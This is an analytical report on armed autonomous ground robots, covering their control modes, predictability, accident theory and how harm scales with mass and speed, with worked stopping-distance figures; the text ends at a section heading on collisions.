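# Armed Autonomous Ground Robots: Assurance, Predictability and the Effect of Size on Harm

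## Armed ground robots and how they are controlled

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle or walking machine that carries a weapon. The term covers both machines that a soldier steers and fires by radio and machines that use software to drive, search or shoot. The smallest weigh a few dozen kilograms and can climb stairs, while the largest are tracked vehicles that weigh about ten tonnes and carry an automatic cannon. Armies want them mainly because they can go without a crew to where enemy fire is heaviest.

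This range of sizes suggests a rule of thumb that larger machines do more harm when something goes wrong, and so need stronger evidence of safety before anyone fields them. Whether the rule holds depends on each machine's weight, speed and weapons, and on which of its actions a person still controls. Manufacturers' descriptions are often vague about which actions those are.

### Examples from 66 kg to ten tonnes

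CODiAQ (Controller-Operated Direct-Action Quadruped) is a four-legged robot from the weapons company Skyborne Technologies. It carries either a 12-gauge shotgun or a 40 mm grenade launcher, and weighs 66 kg with the launcher loaded, according to Skyborne Technologies' *CODiAQ*. One person operates it over a radio link. Swapping the weapon and reloading each take 90 seconds, and the robot runs for two and a quarter hours.

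Skyborne lists no speed for CODiAQ. Its body is a Vision 60, a commercial walking robot, according to the Ukrainian news article *Чи готові автономні системи взяти на себе вогневу підтримку в сучасних конфліктах* (24 Kanal). Ghost Robotics' *Versatility in Motion* gives the Vision 60 a standard walk of 0.9 m/s and a sprint of 2.4 m/s, but notes that speed depends on load and terrain. The bare robot weighs 51 kg and has a rated payload of 10 kg. CODiAQ with its launcher weighs 15 kg more than the bare robot, so it may well be slower than the sprint figure.

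THeMIS, a tracked carrier from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, is about 27 times as heavy. Its combat version weighs 1,810 kg and reaches 20 km/h, according to Milrem Robotics' *THeMIS Combat with GUARDIAN 2.0 RWS* (2025). It has a remote weapon station, a powered mount with cameras that an operator can aim and fire from up to 10 km away with a clear line of sight. Its standard weapons are a 12.7 mm machine gun and a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. EDGE Group's *THeMIS CASEVAC* lists 1,650 kg and the same top speed for the casualty-evacuation version, which has no gun. Arming the vehicle therefore hardly changes the harm it would do by running into someone, but it lets an operator harm people several hundred metres away.

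GEREON, from the German company ARX Robotics, is a light vehicle for similar work, with a claimed payload of up to 500 kg (Janes, 2025). ARX has paired it with SABER, a remote weapon station from the Ukrainian firm Roboneers. According to The News International's *Germany and Ukraine test armed ground robots to minimize frontline casualties*, SABER can take the same kinds of machine gun and grenade launcher as THeMIS.

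The heaviest of these examples is the Ripsaw M5, a tracked vehicle from a division of the American manufacturer Textron. The current brochure, Textron Systems' *RIPSAW M5*, lists a combat weight of 10.5 t and a speed of 25 mph, about 11 m/s. An earlier edition, *RIPSAW M5* (2022), lists the same weight but a speed of more than 40 mph, about 18 m/s. Textron gives no reason for the change, and the choice of speed considerably affects any estimate of the damage a runaway M5 could do. Neither edition makes clear whether "t" means metric tonnes or American short tons. If it means short tons, the vehicle would weigh about 9.5 tonnes.

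In July 2021, US Army engineers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, test-fired a 30 mm automatic cannon on an M5 prototype, with a 7.62 mm machine gun mounted beside it, according to The Drive's *Ripsaw Unmanned Mini-Tank Sent To The Army's Shooting Range*. The brochures mention only a "medium caliber cannon".

| Machine | Mass | Top speed | Weapon | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODiAQ (walking) | 66 kg with loaded grenade launcher | None listed; bare robot walks at 0.9 m/s and sprints at 2.4 m/s | 12-gauge shotgun or 40 mm grenade launcher | Skyborne Technologies; Ghost Robotics |
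| THeMIS Combat (tracked) | 1,810 kg | 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) | 12.7 mm machine gun and 40 mm automatic grenade launcher | Milrem Robotics |
| Ripsaw M5 (tracked) | 10.5 t, type of ton unclear | 25 mph (11 m/s); more than 40 mph (18 m/s) in the 2022 edition | 30 mm cannon and 7.62 mm machine gun | Textron Systems; Textron Systems for 2022; The Drive for the weapon |

Mass rises roughly 150-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom, but armament is only loosely related to mass. The 66 kg robot and the vehicle of nearly two tonnes can both carry a grenade launcher of the same calibre, though not the same model. Damage potential, the harm a failing machine could do before someone corrects it or it stops, therefore depends on more than weight.

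### Driving, detecting, aiming and firing

When manufacturers call a robot autonomous, they may mean any of four functions, which engineers can automate separately.

Driving means choosing a path and following it, and software can take over small parts of this task. Ghost Robotics says the Vision 60 can avoid obstacles while a person steers, replay a route that an operator has recorded, or navigate without satellite positioning by using a map it builds with laser ranging.

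Detecting means finding an object of interest in the sensor data and following it from one image to the next. Milrem Robotics claims that the better of the two infrared cameras available on the THeMIS weapon station can detect a target 2.3 m square, about the size of a vehicle seen from the front, at a range of at least 17.3 km, recognise it at 5.4 km and identify it at 3.6 km. Detection usually means establishing only that something is there, recognition means establishing its general type, and identification means establishing the particular kind of vehicle. Between 5.4 km and the limit of its detection range, the camera can therefore show that an object is there but not what type it is.

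Aiming means pointing the weapon so that the shot lands where someone intends. Parts of aiming are automatic even on a robot that a person controls throughout. The THeMIS mount has gyroscopes to steady the gun while the vehicle moves, a laser to measure distance and a ballistic calculator to work out the correction for each shot.

Firing means deciding to shoot and releasing the weapon. Automation can also restrict firing, since the operators of the same mount can set zones into which the gun will not fire.

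The Ripsaw M5 illustrates how separate these functions are. In the 2021 test, operators fired its cannon from a control station inside a modified Bradley, a crewed armoured vehicle. The Drive reported that the Army expected such robots to work under direct human control at first and to gain autonomy later. The Army has since used a robot on the same chassis to open a lane through a minefield with an explosive line charge. Software drove the robot in that case, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*.

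### The Fort Knox trial of October 2026

That driving software comes from RACER, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. RACER aims for uncrewed vehicles to cross rough country at least as fast as a human driver could. On 15 October 2026 DARPA used the software at Fort Knox, Kentucky, to send four vehicles hunting for targets as a team. Campbell and Slayton (2026) reported in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that US European Command had asked for the trial to find out whether such vehicles could locate enemy forces ahead of American troops.

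OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* relays an Army account of the trial, which began with a simulated tip from satellite images. An operator assigned the mission by marking a grid over passable ground, and the vehicles navigated with their own sensors. One vehicle went ahead while three waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket struck a target about 300 yards (275 m) away. The fourth vehicle came forward as the leader reached the crest.

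The robots moved, detected and tracked automatically, but a human decided whether to fire. For each detection, the operator received a cropped image of what the robot had seen and chose how to respond. The robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The trial revealed little about aiming because the rocket was simulated.

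The team ran the whole sequence from satellite image to terrain for the first time, in front of about two dozen official visitors. OKDiario notes that the Army has published no figures for hits, misses or response times. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the vehicles flagged the wrong object or how long the operator looked at a picture before approving a shot, both of which affect how much protection the human approval gave. A cropped image leaves out most of the object's surroundings, so an operator who must decide from that alone may miss something that would have changed the decision. DARPA planned a further trial with soldiers for December.

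### Modes of control and kinds of failure

Under plain remote control, a person makes every decision and the machine carries it out. Beyond that there are three modes of operation:

- In semi-autonomous operation, the machine does part of the work itself but attacks only targets that a human has chosen or approved.
- In supervised operation, also called supervised autonomy, the machine acts on its own while a human watches and can stop it.
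- In fully autonomous operation, the machine acts on its own and no human is in a position to stop it in time.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Both fully autonomous robots and robots that fire in the supervised mode meet this definition. The Fort Knox vehicles do not meet it, because a person approved each simulated engagement.

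A single machine can use different control modes for different functions, so calling the whole vehicle "autonomous" or "human-controlled" hides those differences. At Fort Knox, the vehicles drove themselves under the supervision of operators, who followed their movements from a control room, but fired semi-autonomously.

Whether a robot is supervised or fully autonomous in practice also depends on circumstances. A supervisor needs a working radio link, a view of what the robot is doing and enough time to react. If the enemy jams the link, or the robot acts within half a second, the supervisor cannot intervene. Losing the link is less dangerous with semi-autonomous firing, provided that the robot holds its fire until it receives approval.

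The four functions also help to distinguish unintended movement from unintended engagement. Unintended movement is motion that the operators did not want, such as running into someone, rolling down a slope, failing to stop or driving into the wrong area. It mostly comes from faults in driving, and the vehicle's mass and speed largely determine how severe it is. Unintended engagement is the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to attack. It can come from a false detection, bad aim, a faulty trigger circuit or a human who approves the wrong picture, and it has little to do with the vehicle's weight.

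A navigation error can lead to a firing error. A robot that strays a few hundred metres off its route brings different people within range of its gun. If its software has also lost track of its position, any no-fire zone that depends on position may cover the wrong ground.

Engineers guard against both through verification, validation and assurance. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification fits the real task. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system will behave acceptably under stated conditions.

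Verification checks whether a robot meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right. To verify a no-fire zone, for example, testers would repeatedly order the gun to fire into the zone and confirm that it never does. To validate it, they would ask whether a fixed zone protects the right people, since friendly troops and civilians move about. A robot that passes verification can still be dangerous if its specification is wrong, so assurance would need both results, along with a statement of the terrain, weather and interference in which they hold.

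### Use in Ukraine and elsewhere

Armies have adopted armed ground robots more slowly than armed drones, and Shephard Media's *Armed UGVs become a mature reality as battlefield roles expand* treats Ukraine as the main exception. Ukraine is buying ground robots in large numbers, but most are unarmed. It announced plans to procure 25,000 ground robots of all types in the first half of 2026, according to Defence Blog's *European UGV maker sends hundreds more ground robots to Ukraine* (2026), and in May ARX Robotics won a contract for several hundred more GEREONs. According to Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, ground robots in the war carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and scout, and fight only in some situations.

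The armed versions of the Western machines are at an earlier stage. The GEREONs that Ukrainian units have used heavily are unarmed. The pairing of GEREON with SABER has passed its first integration tests, and The News International describes frontline use as the next step. Barton (2025), in *Grenade launcher RWS integrated onto THeMIS UGV for Ukraine*, reported that Milrem Robotics fitted a THeMIS with a Ukrainian weapon station carrying a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher and tested it with live fire in Ukraine.

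Ukrainian-built systems have been used more at the front. According to a company profile on Summiteer, Roboneers' equipment, including its Rys Pro robot and the SABER station, has been used in more than 15,000 frontline missions. The count is the company's own and does not separate missions in which a weapon fired from deliveries of food and ammunition.

Uncrewed vehicles in the United States had until mid-2026 been "largely tele-operated and remote-controlled", according to Overland AI (2026), in an announcement of a production contract for self-driving vehicles to support Marine Corps air-defence units. Overland AI sells self-driving vehicles, so it has an interest in drawing this contrast, but it makes valid if limited objections to remote control, which ties an operator to one vehicle and fails when communications fail. Skyborne's CODiAQ robot is only now reaching users. According to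 24 Kanal, a safety review has cleared the robot for operational tests and combat evaluations, Skyborne is to deliver 14 robots and 28 weapon modules under a 6.5 million dollar contract, and live-fire training for operators is planned for October 2026.

There is very little public evidence that software performs any of the four functions on ground robots in combat. SABER's operators direct its fire from a distance. GEREON's operators control it by radio, mobile network or the Starlink satellite service, according to UNITED24 Media. Many of these robots probably steady the gun automatically, since stabilised mounts are normal equipment. None of the 2026 accounts from Ukraine cited here documents a ground robot choosing a target and firing at it without a human decision. It may still have happened, since neither side has much reason to publish such details during a war.

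The evidence for automatic driving is stronger, but it comes from trials and exercises. One was at Fort Knox. In another, a training battle at Fort Irwin, California, in November 2025, soldiers used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance, according to Inside GNSS.

The evidence for automated detection and aiming on armed robots comes mostly from manufacturers' claims. Skyborne Technologies (2025) advertises AI target recognition, says that CODiAQ "operates autonomously" and claims that it can engage several targets in quick succession. Skyborne also says that a single user operates the robot with a handheld controller, and 24 Kanal explains the autonomy as movement and navigation. If 24 Kanal is right, the robot drives itself but a person still decides when to shoot. Skyborne's announcement gives no error rates for target recognition, so a buyer cannot tell from it how often the software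 would mark the wrong person.

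## What it means for a robot's behaviour to be predictable

Predictability is how well a trained operator can say in advance what a robot will do, and where it will fail, in a given setting. An error rate measures how often the software goes wrong, but a soldier working beside the robot also needs to know when. Because predictability depends on the operator and the setting as well as the machine, the same robot can be predictable to its usual crew on their own training ground but not to a replacement crew in a wood they have never seen.

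Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. Their definition covers both successes and mistakes, because it concerns whether anyone could foresee the outcome when the system went into use. They add that a system with no design errors can still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. For example, a supply robot ordered to take the shortest passable route might drive through the yard of an occupied farmhouse, which would meet its specification but surprise its crew.

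According to IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, predictability comes in degrees that could in theory be expressed as probabilities. In practice there is no common scale. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) summarised several years of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and concluded that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. It varies with the surroundings and with how well the operators understand the system, so a measurement made with one crew on one test range may not hold for another crew elsewhere.

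The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, knowing how a weapon works, from predictability in the broad sense, knowing what will happen when it is used. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) illustrates the difference with an anti-personnel landmine. The mine's mechanism is highly predictable because it goes off whenever something above a certain weight presses on it, but its consequences are unpredictable because nobody knows who will step on it or when. An armed robot that fired at any warm, upright shape beyond a line on the map would also be unpredictable in the broad sense, however simple its software.

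*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) separates technical predictability, which is whether a system performs as well in use as it did in testing, from operational predictability, which is whether people can anticipate its individual actions. A robot that reaches 95% of its waypoints both on the test range and in the field is technically predictable, even if nobody can tell which way it will go round the next pond. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) warns that autonomous systems will not always perform in the real world as they did in development or testing, so technical predictability cannot be assumed.

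### Reliability, determinism and explainability

Three other properties are easy to mistake for predictability. Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended. Determinism means that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Explainability means that people can find out why the system did what it did.

A single imaginary robot can show how these come apart. It carries ammunition along a track through a wood, and each of the four versions below has one of the properties without the other three:

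- The predictable version has a camera system that mistakes tall grass for a wall, for reasons that nobody can extract from its software. Its route planner makes some random choices, so it halts at a slightly different spot each time. Most trips fail, but the crew know that it will stop wherever the grass is high.
- The reliable version arrives on 99 trips out of 100. It also plans with some randomness and has an opaque camera system, and nobody can say which path it will take or where the hundredth trip will go wrong.
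- The deterministic version makes no random choices, so engineers who replay a sensor recording always get the same path. Outdoors the light and the leaves never repeat exactly, and a small change in a shadow can send the robot into a ditch. This happens often, and nobody can foresee it or work out the reason.
- The explainable version keeps a readable log, from which engineers can trace each failure to a cause such as a track slipping on a wet root. It fails often and its planner makes random choices, so the crew learn the cause only after the robot is stuck.

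The difference between reliability and predictability affects what a crew can do about failures. Suppose one robot fails on 10 missions in every 100, the 10 that cross wet slopes, and another fails on 2 in 100 for no detectable reason. The first robot is less reliable, but its crew can keep it off wet slopes and complete the other 90 missions without a failure. The second robot's crew must either accept about two failures in every 100 missions or not use the robot.

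### The unknown boundary of failure

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) bases his account of human control on this ability to keep a machine away from the conditions in which it fails. He argues that to control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and to correct it if it does something else. The less the operator can correct the system, because the communications link is poor or the machine is fast, the more control depends on prediction.

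According to Scharre, complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, so it is a misunderstanding to call them unpredictable. But nobody can check their behaviour under all conditions, so the operator does not know exactly where the safe conditions end.

Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone involved knew that the date line existed, but they had not learned from testing what crossing it would do to the software. A pilot could have flown the aircraft for years on one side of the line without any warning of the failure. Scharre takes the story from a retired general's remarks on television, so the details may be less certain than those in an accident report.

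Software errors also make a robot's behaviour harder to predict. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at that rate, a million-line program would contain 100 to 500 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but the developers could not say in advance which ones mattered. Engineers can prove some properties of a program mathematically, but the proof covers only the conditions they have specified.

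More sophisticated software makes a robot more capable but harder to predict. The robot can cope with more kinds of ground and obstacles, so it meets its limits less often. But it also has more internal states, and its operators will find it harder to work out where those limits are. For example, a remotely controlled robot that stops at every bush is tiresome to use but easy to understand. If it instead drives through most bushes and occasionally through a fence, it is more useful, but its crew may have little idea which fences it will drive through.

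Some of this unpredictability is deliberate. People let a robot choose its own path because they cannot list every tree and rock in advance. It rarely matters which side of a tree the robot passes, so an operator can tolerate uncertainty about many of its movements, provided there is good evidence about the few actions that could kill someone, such as failing to stop for a person lying in the grass.

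### Why land is difficult

Armed forces already use some autonomous weapons, mostly in conditions that make their behaviour easier to predict. The ICRC cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. These generally attack objects such as missiles or radars, often at sea or around military bases, and mostly operate in autonomous mode for limited periods. Most do not move. Almost none of these restrictions apply to an armed robot on patrol.

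The ground causes many of the difficulties. Tall grass reflects the light from a laser range-finder much as a solid obstacle does, and it can hide a ditch or a wounded soldier. A slope that a tracked vehicle climbs easily in dry weather may be impassable after rain, and a vehicle that is stable going straight up may tip over when it turns across the slope. Cameras show the surface of mud but not its depth. Smoke and dust block ordinary cameras and scatter laser light. Thermal cameras can work through some smoke, but armies also make smoke that blocks infrared. Many of these conditions change within hours, so a safe trip along a route in the morning is weak evidence that the route will be safe in the evening.

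People are even harder to identify correctly. Soldiers from both sides may be within a few dozen metres of each other, in similar clothing, with little more than a helmet showing above a wall. Some will be wounded or trying to surrender. Civilians may be sheltering in the same buildings or carrying tools that look like weapons from a distance. The situation can also change while the robot is on its way, so that a correct judgement no longer holds. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists such changes after launch as a possible cause of failure.

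An enemy can also interfere deliberately by jamming the radio link, feeding the robot false position signals or setting out decoys. Unlike weather or mud, an enemy who finds a condition that makes the robot fail will create it again. Past performance is then a poor guide to how often the robot will fail, because that depends partly on what the enemy has learned.

Predictable behaviour can help an enemy. Scharre describes "behavioral hacking", in which an opponent exploits a system's predictable behaviour to manipulate it. If a robot always stops for a person in its path, an enemy can halt it with a mannequin. The rule may still be worth having, since a stationary robot is usually less dangerous than one that keeps driving towards people. But designers need to choose behaviour that remains acceptable when the enemy knows about it.

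In 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested robotic ground vehicles against deliberate interference in an Australian trial called TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment). The testers used electronic and laser attacks against the vehicles and their sensors, and also attacked the vehicles' position and timing signals. The governments' announcements described the kinds of attack and the aim of finding weaknesses, but not the failure rates or what the vehicles did when an attack succeeded. The trial therefore shows that the three armed forces take interference seriously enough to test for it, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how predictable the vehicles were.

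### What learned perception adds

Many robots recognise objects with neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of example images instead of following a programmer's rules. This makes it harder to find the conditions in which the robot will fail. An engineer can read a written rule to see what triggers an action, but where a network fails depends on the images it was trained on and what it learned from them, and even its designers often cannot say what it learned.

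A change of scenery can matter more than a change of target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes a scenario in which a targeting model trained on images of forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A human gunner who knows what a tank looks like among trees will usually recognise one on sand, but the model may have learned to rely partly on the trees. The paper uses the scenario to illustrate the risk and gives no measured error rate for a fielded weapon.

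A network can also be wrong with high confidence. Scharre recounts a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers identified patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Designers often plan for a robot to ask a human when its confidence is low, but this does not catch confident mistakes. The experiment does not show how often such mistakes would happen in the field, since the researchers made the images specifically to fool the networks, and networks and training methods have changed a great deal since. It still matters because the mistakes were unlike human ones, so an operator could not anticipate them by imagining what might confuse a person.

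Recent experience with self-driving cars suggests that the difficulty persists. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expects weapons that use AI to have the same problems as those cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and latent failure modes, which are faults that stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger them. On balance, armed ground robots will probably do worse than the cars. Cars drive faster and in denser traffic than most ground robots, but nobody is trying to destroy them. They also drive on marked roads for which developers can collect vast amounts of data, which ought to make perception easier than it is in a wood under shellfire.

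Cummings is particularly critical of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and of agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks by itself. She considers both highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because they introduce uncontrolled non-determinism, meaning that the same situation can produce different outputs. An army could remove some of that randomness by fixing the software's settings, but even a deterministic system might misread the terrain.

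These weaknesses also affect robots that wait for human approval. Operators who see a cropped picture, as at Fort Knox, need to know roughly when the software that supplied it is likely to be wrong. Otherwise they may trust the machine too much, which is known as automation bias.

### The normal-accidents argument

If engineers cannot find every failure by testing, perhaps careful design could still prevent the serious ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some systems it cannot. UNIDIR applied his argument to autonomous weapons, and it runs roughly as follows:

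1. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. A single component may serve several functions, so when something goes wrong it is unclear which part has failed.
2. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts. A fault in one affects the next immediately, before anyone has time to understand it.
3. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sometimes combine and spread faster than people can respond. There are too many possible combinations for designers to find and remove them all.
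4. Extra safety devices do not fully solve this, because they add parts and connections of their own.
5. Some serious accidents will therefore happen eventually, however careful the designers and operators are.

Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they follow from the structure of the system, not that they are frequent. For example, a ground robot might have a weak battery that also powers its navigation computer. As the robot strains up a muddy bank, the voltage drops and the computer restarts with a wrong estimate of the robot's position. The no-fire zone now covers an empty field instead of the area it was meant to protect. Each part has done roughly what its makers would expect, and the operator sees only a brief flicker on the screen.

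UNIDIR supports the argument with the Chernobyl reactor accident, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster. These show that organisations with training, planning and backup equipment can still suffer catastrophes, but not how often this happens, because a list of disasters leaves out all the similar systems that ran without one. This gap is serious because an accident that is inevitable in the long run might come next month or in a thousand years, and an army would make very different decisions in the two cases.

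The premise about tight coupling also holds less firmly for ground robots than for reactors or aircraft. The ICRC observes that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A ground robot usually can stop, which gives a person time to work out what has happened. Requiring human approval before each shot also adds slack between a false detection and a death. A robot that fires without approval lacks that slack, so Perrow's argument applies to it more strongly. However, human involvement does not fully solve the problem. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased operators' workload and left them struggling to understand what the machine was doing.

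The main evidence on the other side comes from research on high-reliability organisations. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which had very few serious accidents for such hazardous, complicated operations. The researchers credited habits such as training constantly, having several people watch the same hazard, reporting small errors promptly and letting junior staff stop an operation. If they are right, the accident rate depends heavily on how people run a system, not only on its structure.

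The space shuttle gives some support to both sides. Scharre reports that NASA teams painstakingly eliminated every error from the shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines of code. He doubts anyone could afford to do the same for much larger programs, such as the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter. Extreme care can thus make one component close to faultless, but NASA still lost two shuttles, one after a booster seal failed and the other after foam damaged a wing.

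High-reliability research suggests that training helps, but a robot unit under enemy attack may lack the conditions that make it effective. Aircraft carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and learn from small errors because they survive to report them. A robot unit at the front may lose its experienced operators and its machines, along with any record of why a machine failed, and its software may change every few weeks. The enemy also makes the unlucky combinations Perrow described more likely, since he can jam the radio and lay smoke at the same time. Neither Perrow's work nor the high-reliability research measured armed robots, so neither gives a failure rate for them. Together they make a good case for drilling crews hard while still planning for accidents that training does not prevent.

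### The SWORDS robots in Iraq

The best-known case of unexpected behaviour by an armed ground robot involved SWORDS, which was remotely controlled and had no autonomy in targeting. It was about three feet (0.9 m) tall and was adapted from a robot that the US Army used against roadside bombs. It carried an M249 light machine gun and could reach 5 mph (2.2 m/s), according to *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* (Gilmore, 2006). The Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007.

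In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat programmes, discussed them at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh. Popular Mechanics reported his understanding that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", and added that the Army had withdrawn the robots from the battlefield almost immediately. Other outlets embellished the story. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described a thwarted rebellion in which the robots had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers.

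Much of that was wrong. Fahey had also confirmed that the robots never fired when they were not supposed to, and nobody was hurt. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story an urban legend and insisted that the robots were still deployed, as Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq* reported. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) attributed the three movements to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that overheated on a slope. All three happened before the robot received its safety certification in 2006.

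The accounts still disagree about which part moved. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, based on Fahey's talk, that the turret had turned without a command. Years later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved, not the gun, during a demonstration before the deployment. The difference matters less than it may seem, because the gun turns with the chassis. It is also unclear whether these movements alone ended the programme. According to a follow-up in Popular Mechanics, quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*, the companies had never explained the "technical issues" or the loss of funding.

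After the corrections, it is still true that the SWORDS robots went to Iraq, where the Army kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and that the Army never got the 80 further robots it had authorised. There is no record of a robot firing without a command, so in the terms used here, SWORDS had unintended movement but no recorded unintended engagement.

The three movements fit the definition of unpredictability even though each had a simple explanation and engineers could repair the fault afterwards. A loose wire makes and breaks contact as the vehicle shakes, and an operator watching a screen cannot foresee it. The soldiers could not learn from the repairs what other faults remained, and Fahey said that "everybody lost confidence" in the robot. He also said that the Army had rushed the robot's development to meet an urgent request, without thorough engineering. Nobody published the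 number of operating hours before the three movements, so the robot's reliability cannot be calculated.

Keeping the robots behind sandbags made them more predictable by restricting where they could go and whom they could meet. It also removed most of the reason for having them, and Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, asked why the Army should not put the gun on a tripod instead.

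## How harm grows with mass, speed and weapons load

The sandbags around SWORDS could not stop a wire from coming loose, but they limited what the robot could do if one did. Risk depends on both the chance of a failure and the damage potential, or the harm possible before correction. For weapons, Scharre derives damage potential from five factors:

- Inherent hazard is the harm that could result if the machine did its task wrongly. It depends on the armament, the kind of target and the surroundings. A weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars.
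- Time to correction is the delay between the start of a failure and the moment when a person can do something about it.
- Rate of engagement is how quickly the weapon attacks one target after another.
- Ammunition carried, or magazine depth, is the total the weapon can fire before someone reloads it.
- Geographic reach is the area over which the weapon can do harm.

Scharre compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small drone carrying a pistol. The bomber has far more damage potential, even if both are fully autonomous. A heavier machine hits harder and can carry larger weapons and more ammunition, so mass affects damage potential indirectly, though it is not one of the five factors.

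Scharre's example of a self-driving car shows that the damage a machine could do depends on more than its mass. The car is more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. A steering wheel and brake reduce the damage it could do if it is moving slowly and an attentive person is watching. Scharre considers the same controls "merely the illusion of control" in dense traffic at motorway speed with a passenger who is not paying attention.

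A robot can hurt people by moving or by firing. Mass affects these so differently that they need separate calculations.

### Energy and stopping distance

A moving robot has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres per second. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it. Three illustrative cases roughly span the machines described earlier:

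- A walking robot of 50 kg at 3 m/s has ½ × 50 × 3² = 225 joules (J).
- A tracked carrier of 1,600 kg at 5.5 m/s has ½ × 1,600 × 5.5² = 24,200 J, or about 24 kJ.
- A combat vehicle of 10,000 kg at 18 m/s has ½ × 10,000 × 18² = 1,620,000 J, or about 1.6 MJ.

The combat vehicle has 200 times the mass of the walking robot and six times its speed. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the vehicle has 7,200 times the energy. Its speed of 18 m/s is the top speed in the 2022 brochure for the Ripsaw M5. At the 11 m/s in the current brochure, the same mass would have about 0.6 MJ, nearly two-thirds less.

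Energy does not determine how far a vehicle travels once it brakes. If the brakes can use all the grip that the ground offers, the friction force is μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The vehicle stops when friction has absorbed all its kinetic energy, after a distance d:

μmgd = ½mv², so d = v²/(2μg)

In ideal braking, two vehicles travelling at the same speed on the same surface need the same distance to stop, whether they weigh one tonne or ten. The heavier vehicle has more energy to lose, but it also presses harder on the ground and gets proportionally more grip.

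Before braking starts, a person or a system has to detect the fault and send a stop command. If this takes T seconds, a vehicle moving at a constant speed v travels a further distance of vT. The table assumes a friction coefficient μ of 0.5 for firm ground and 0.2 for slippery mud.

| Case | Kinetic energy | Braking distance on firm ground | Braking distance on mud | Distance covered in a 5 s delay |
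|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg at 3 m/s | 225 J | 0.9 m | 2.3 m | 15 m |
| 1,600 kg at 5.5 m/s | 24 kJ | 3.1 m | 7.7 m | 27.5 m |
| 10,000 kg at 18 m/s | 1.6 MJ | 33 m | 83 m | 90 m |

With a delay of five seconds, each machine travels further before braking than while braking, even on mud. On firm ground, the delay accounts for more than half of the stopping distance once T exceeds v/(2μg), which is 1.8 seconds for the combat vehicle and about a third of a second for the walking robot. Better brakes would therefore do little to shorten the stopping distance of a slow robot with an inattentive supervisor.

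Real machines will often need more distance to stop than an ideal machine would. The brakes of the 10,000 kg vehicle have to absorb 1.6 MJ, and they may overheat or be too weak to use all the available grip. A walking robot has to change its steps to stop, and it may fall over instead. If a fault holds the throttle open, the vehicle would speed up during the delay and travel farther than vT.

On a downhill slope at angle θ, the braking distance becomes v²/(2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)), which also doesn't depend on mass. On firm ground, a slope of 10 degrees lengthens the combat vehicle's braking distance from 33 m to about 52 m. On mud with a μ of 0.2, the vehicle would keep sliding down a slope steeper than about 11 degrees however hard it braked.

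### What happens in a collision

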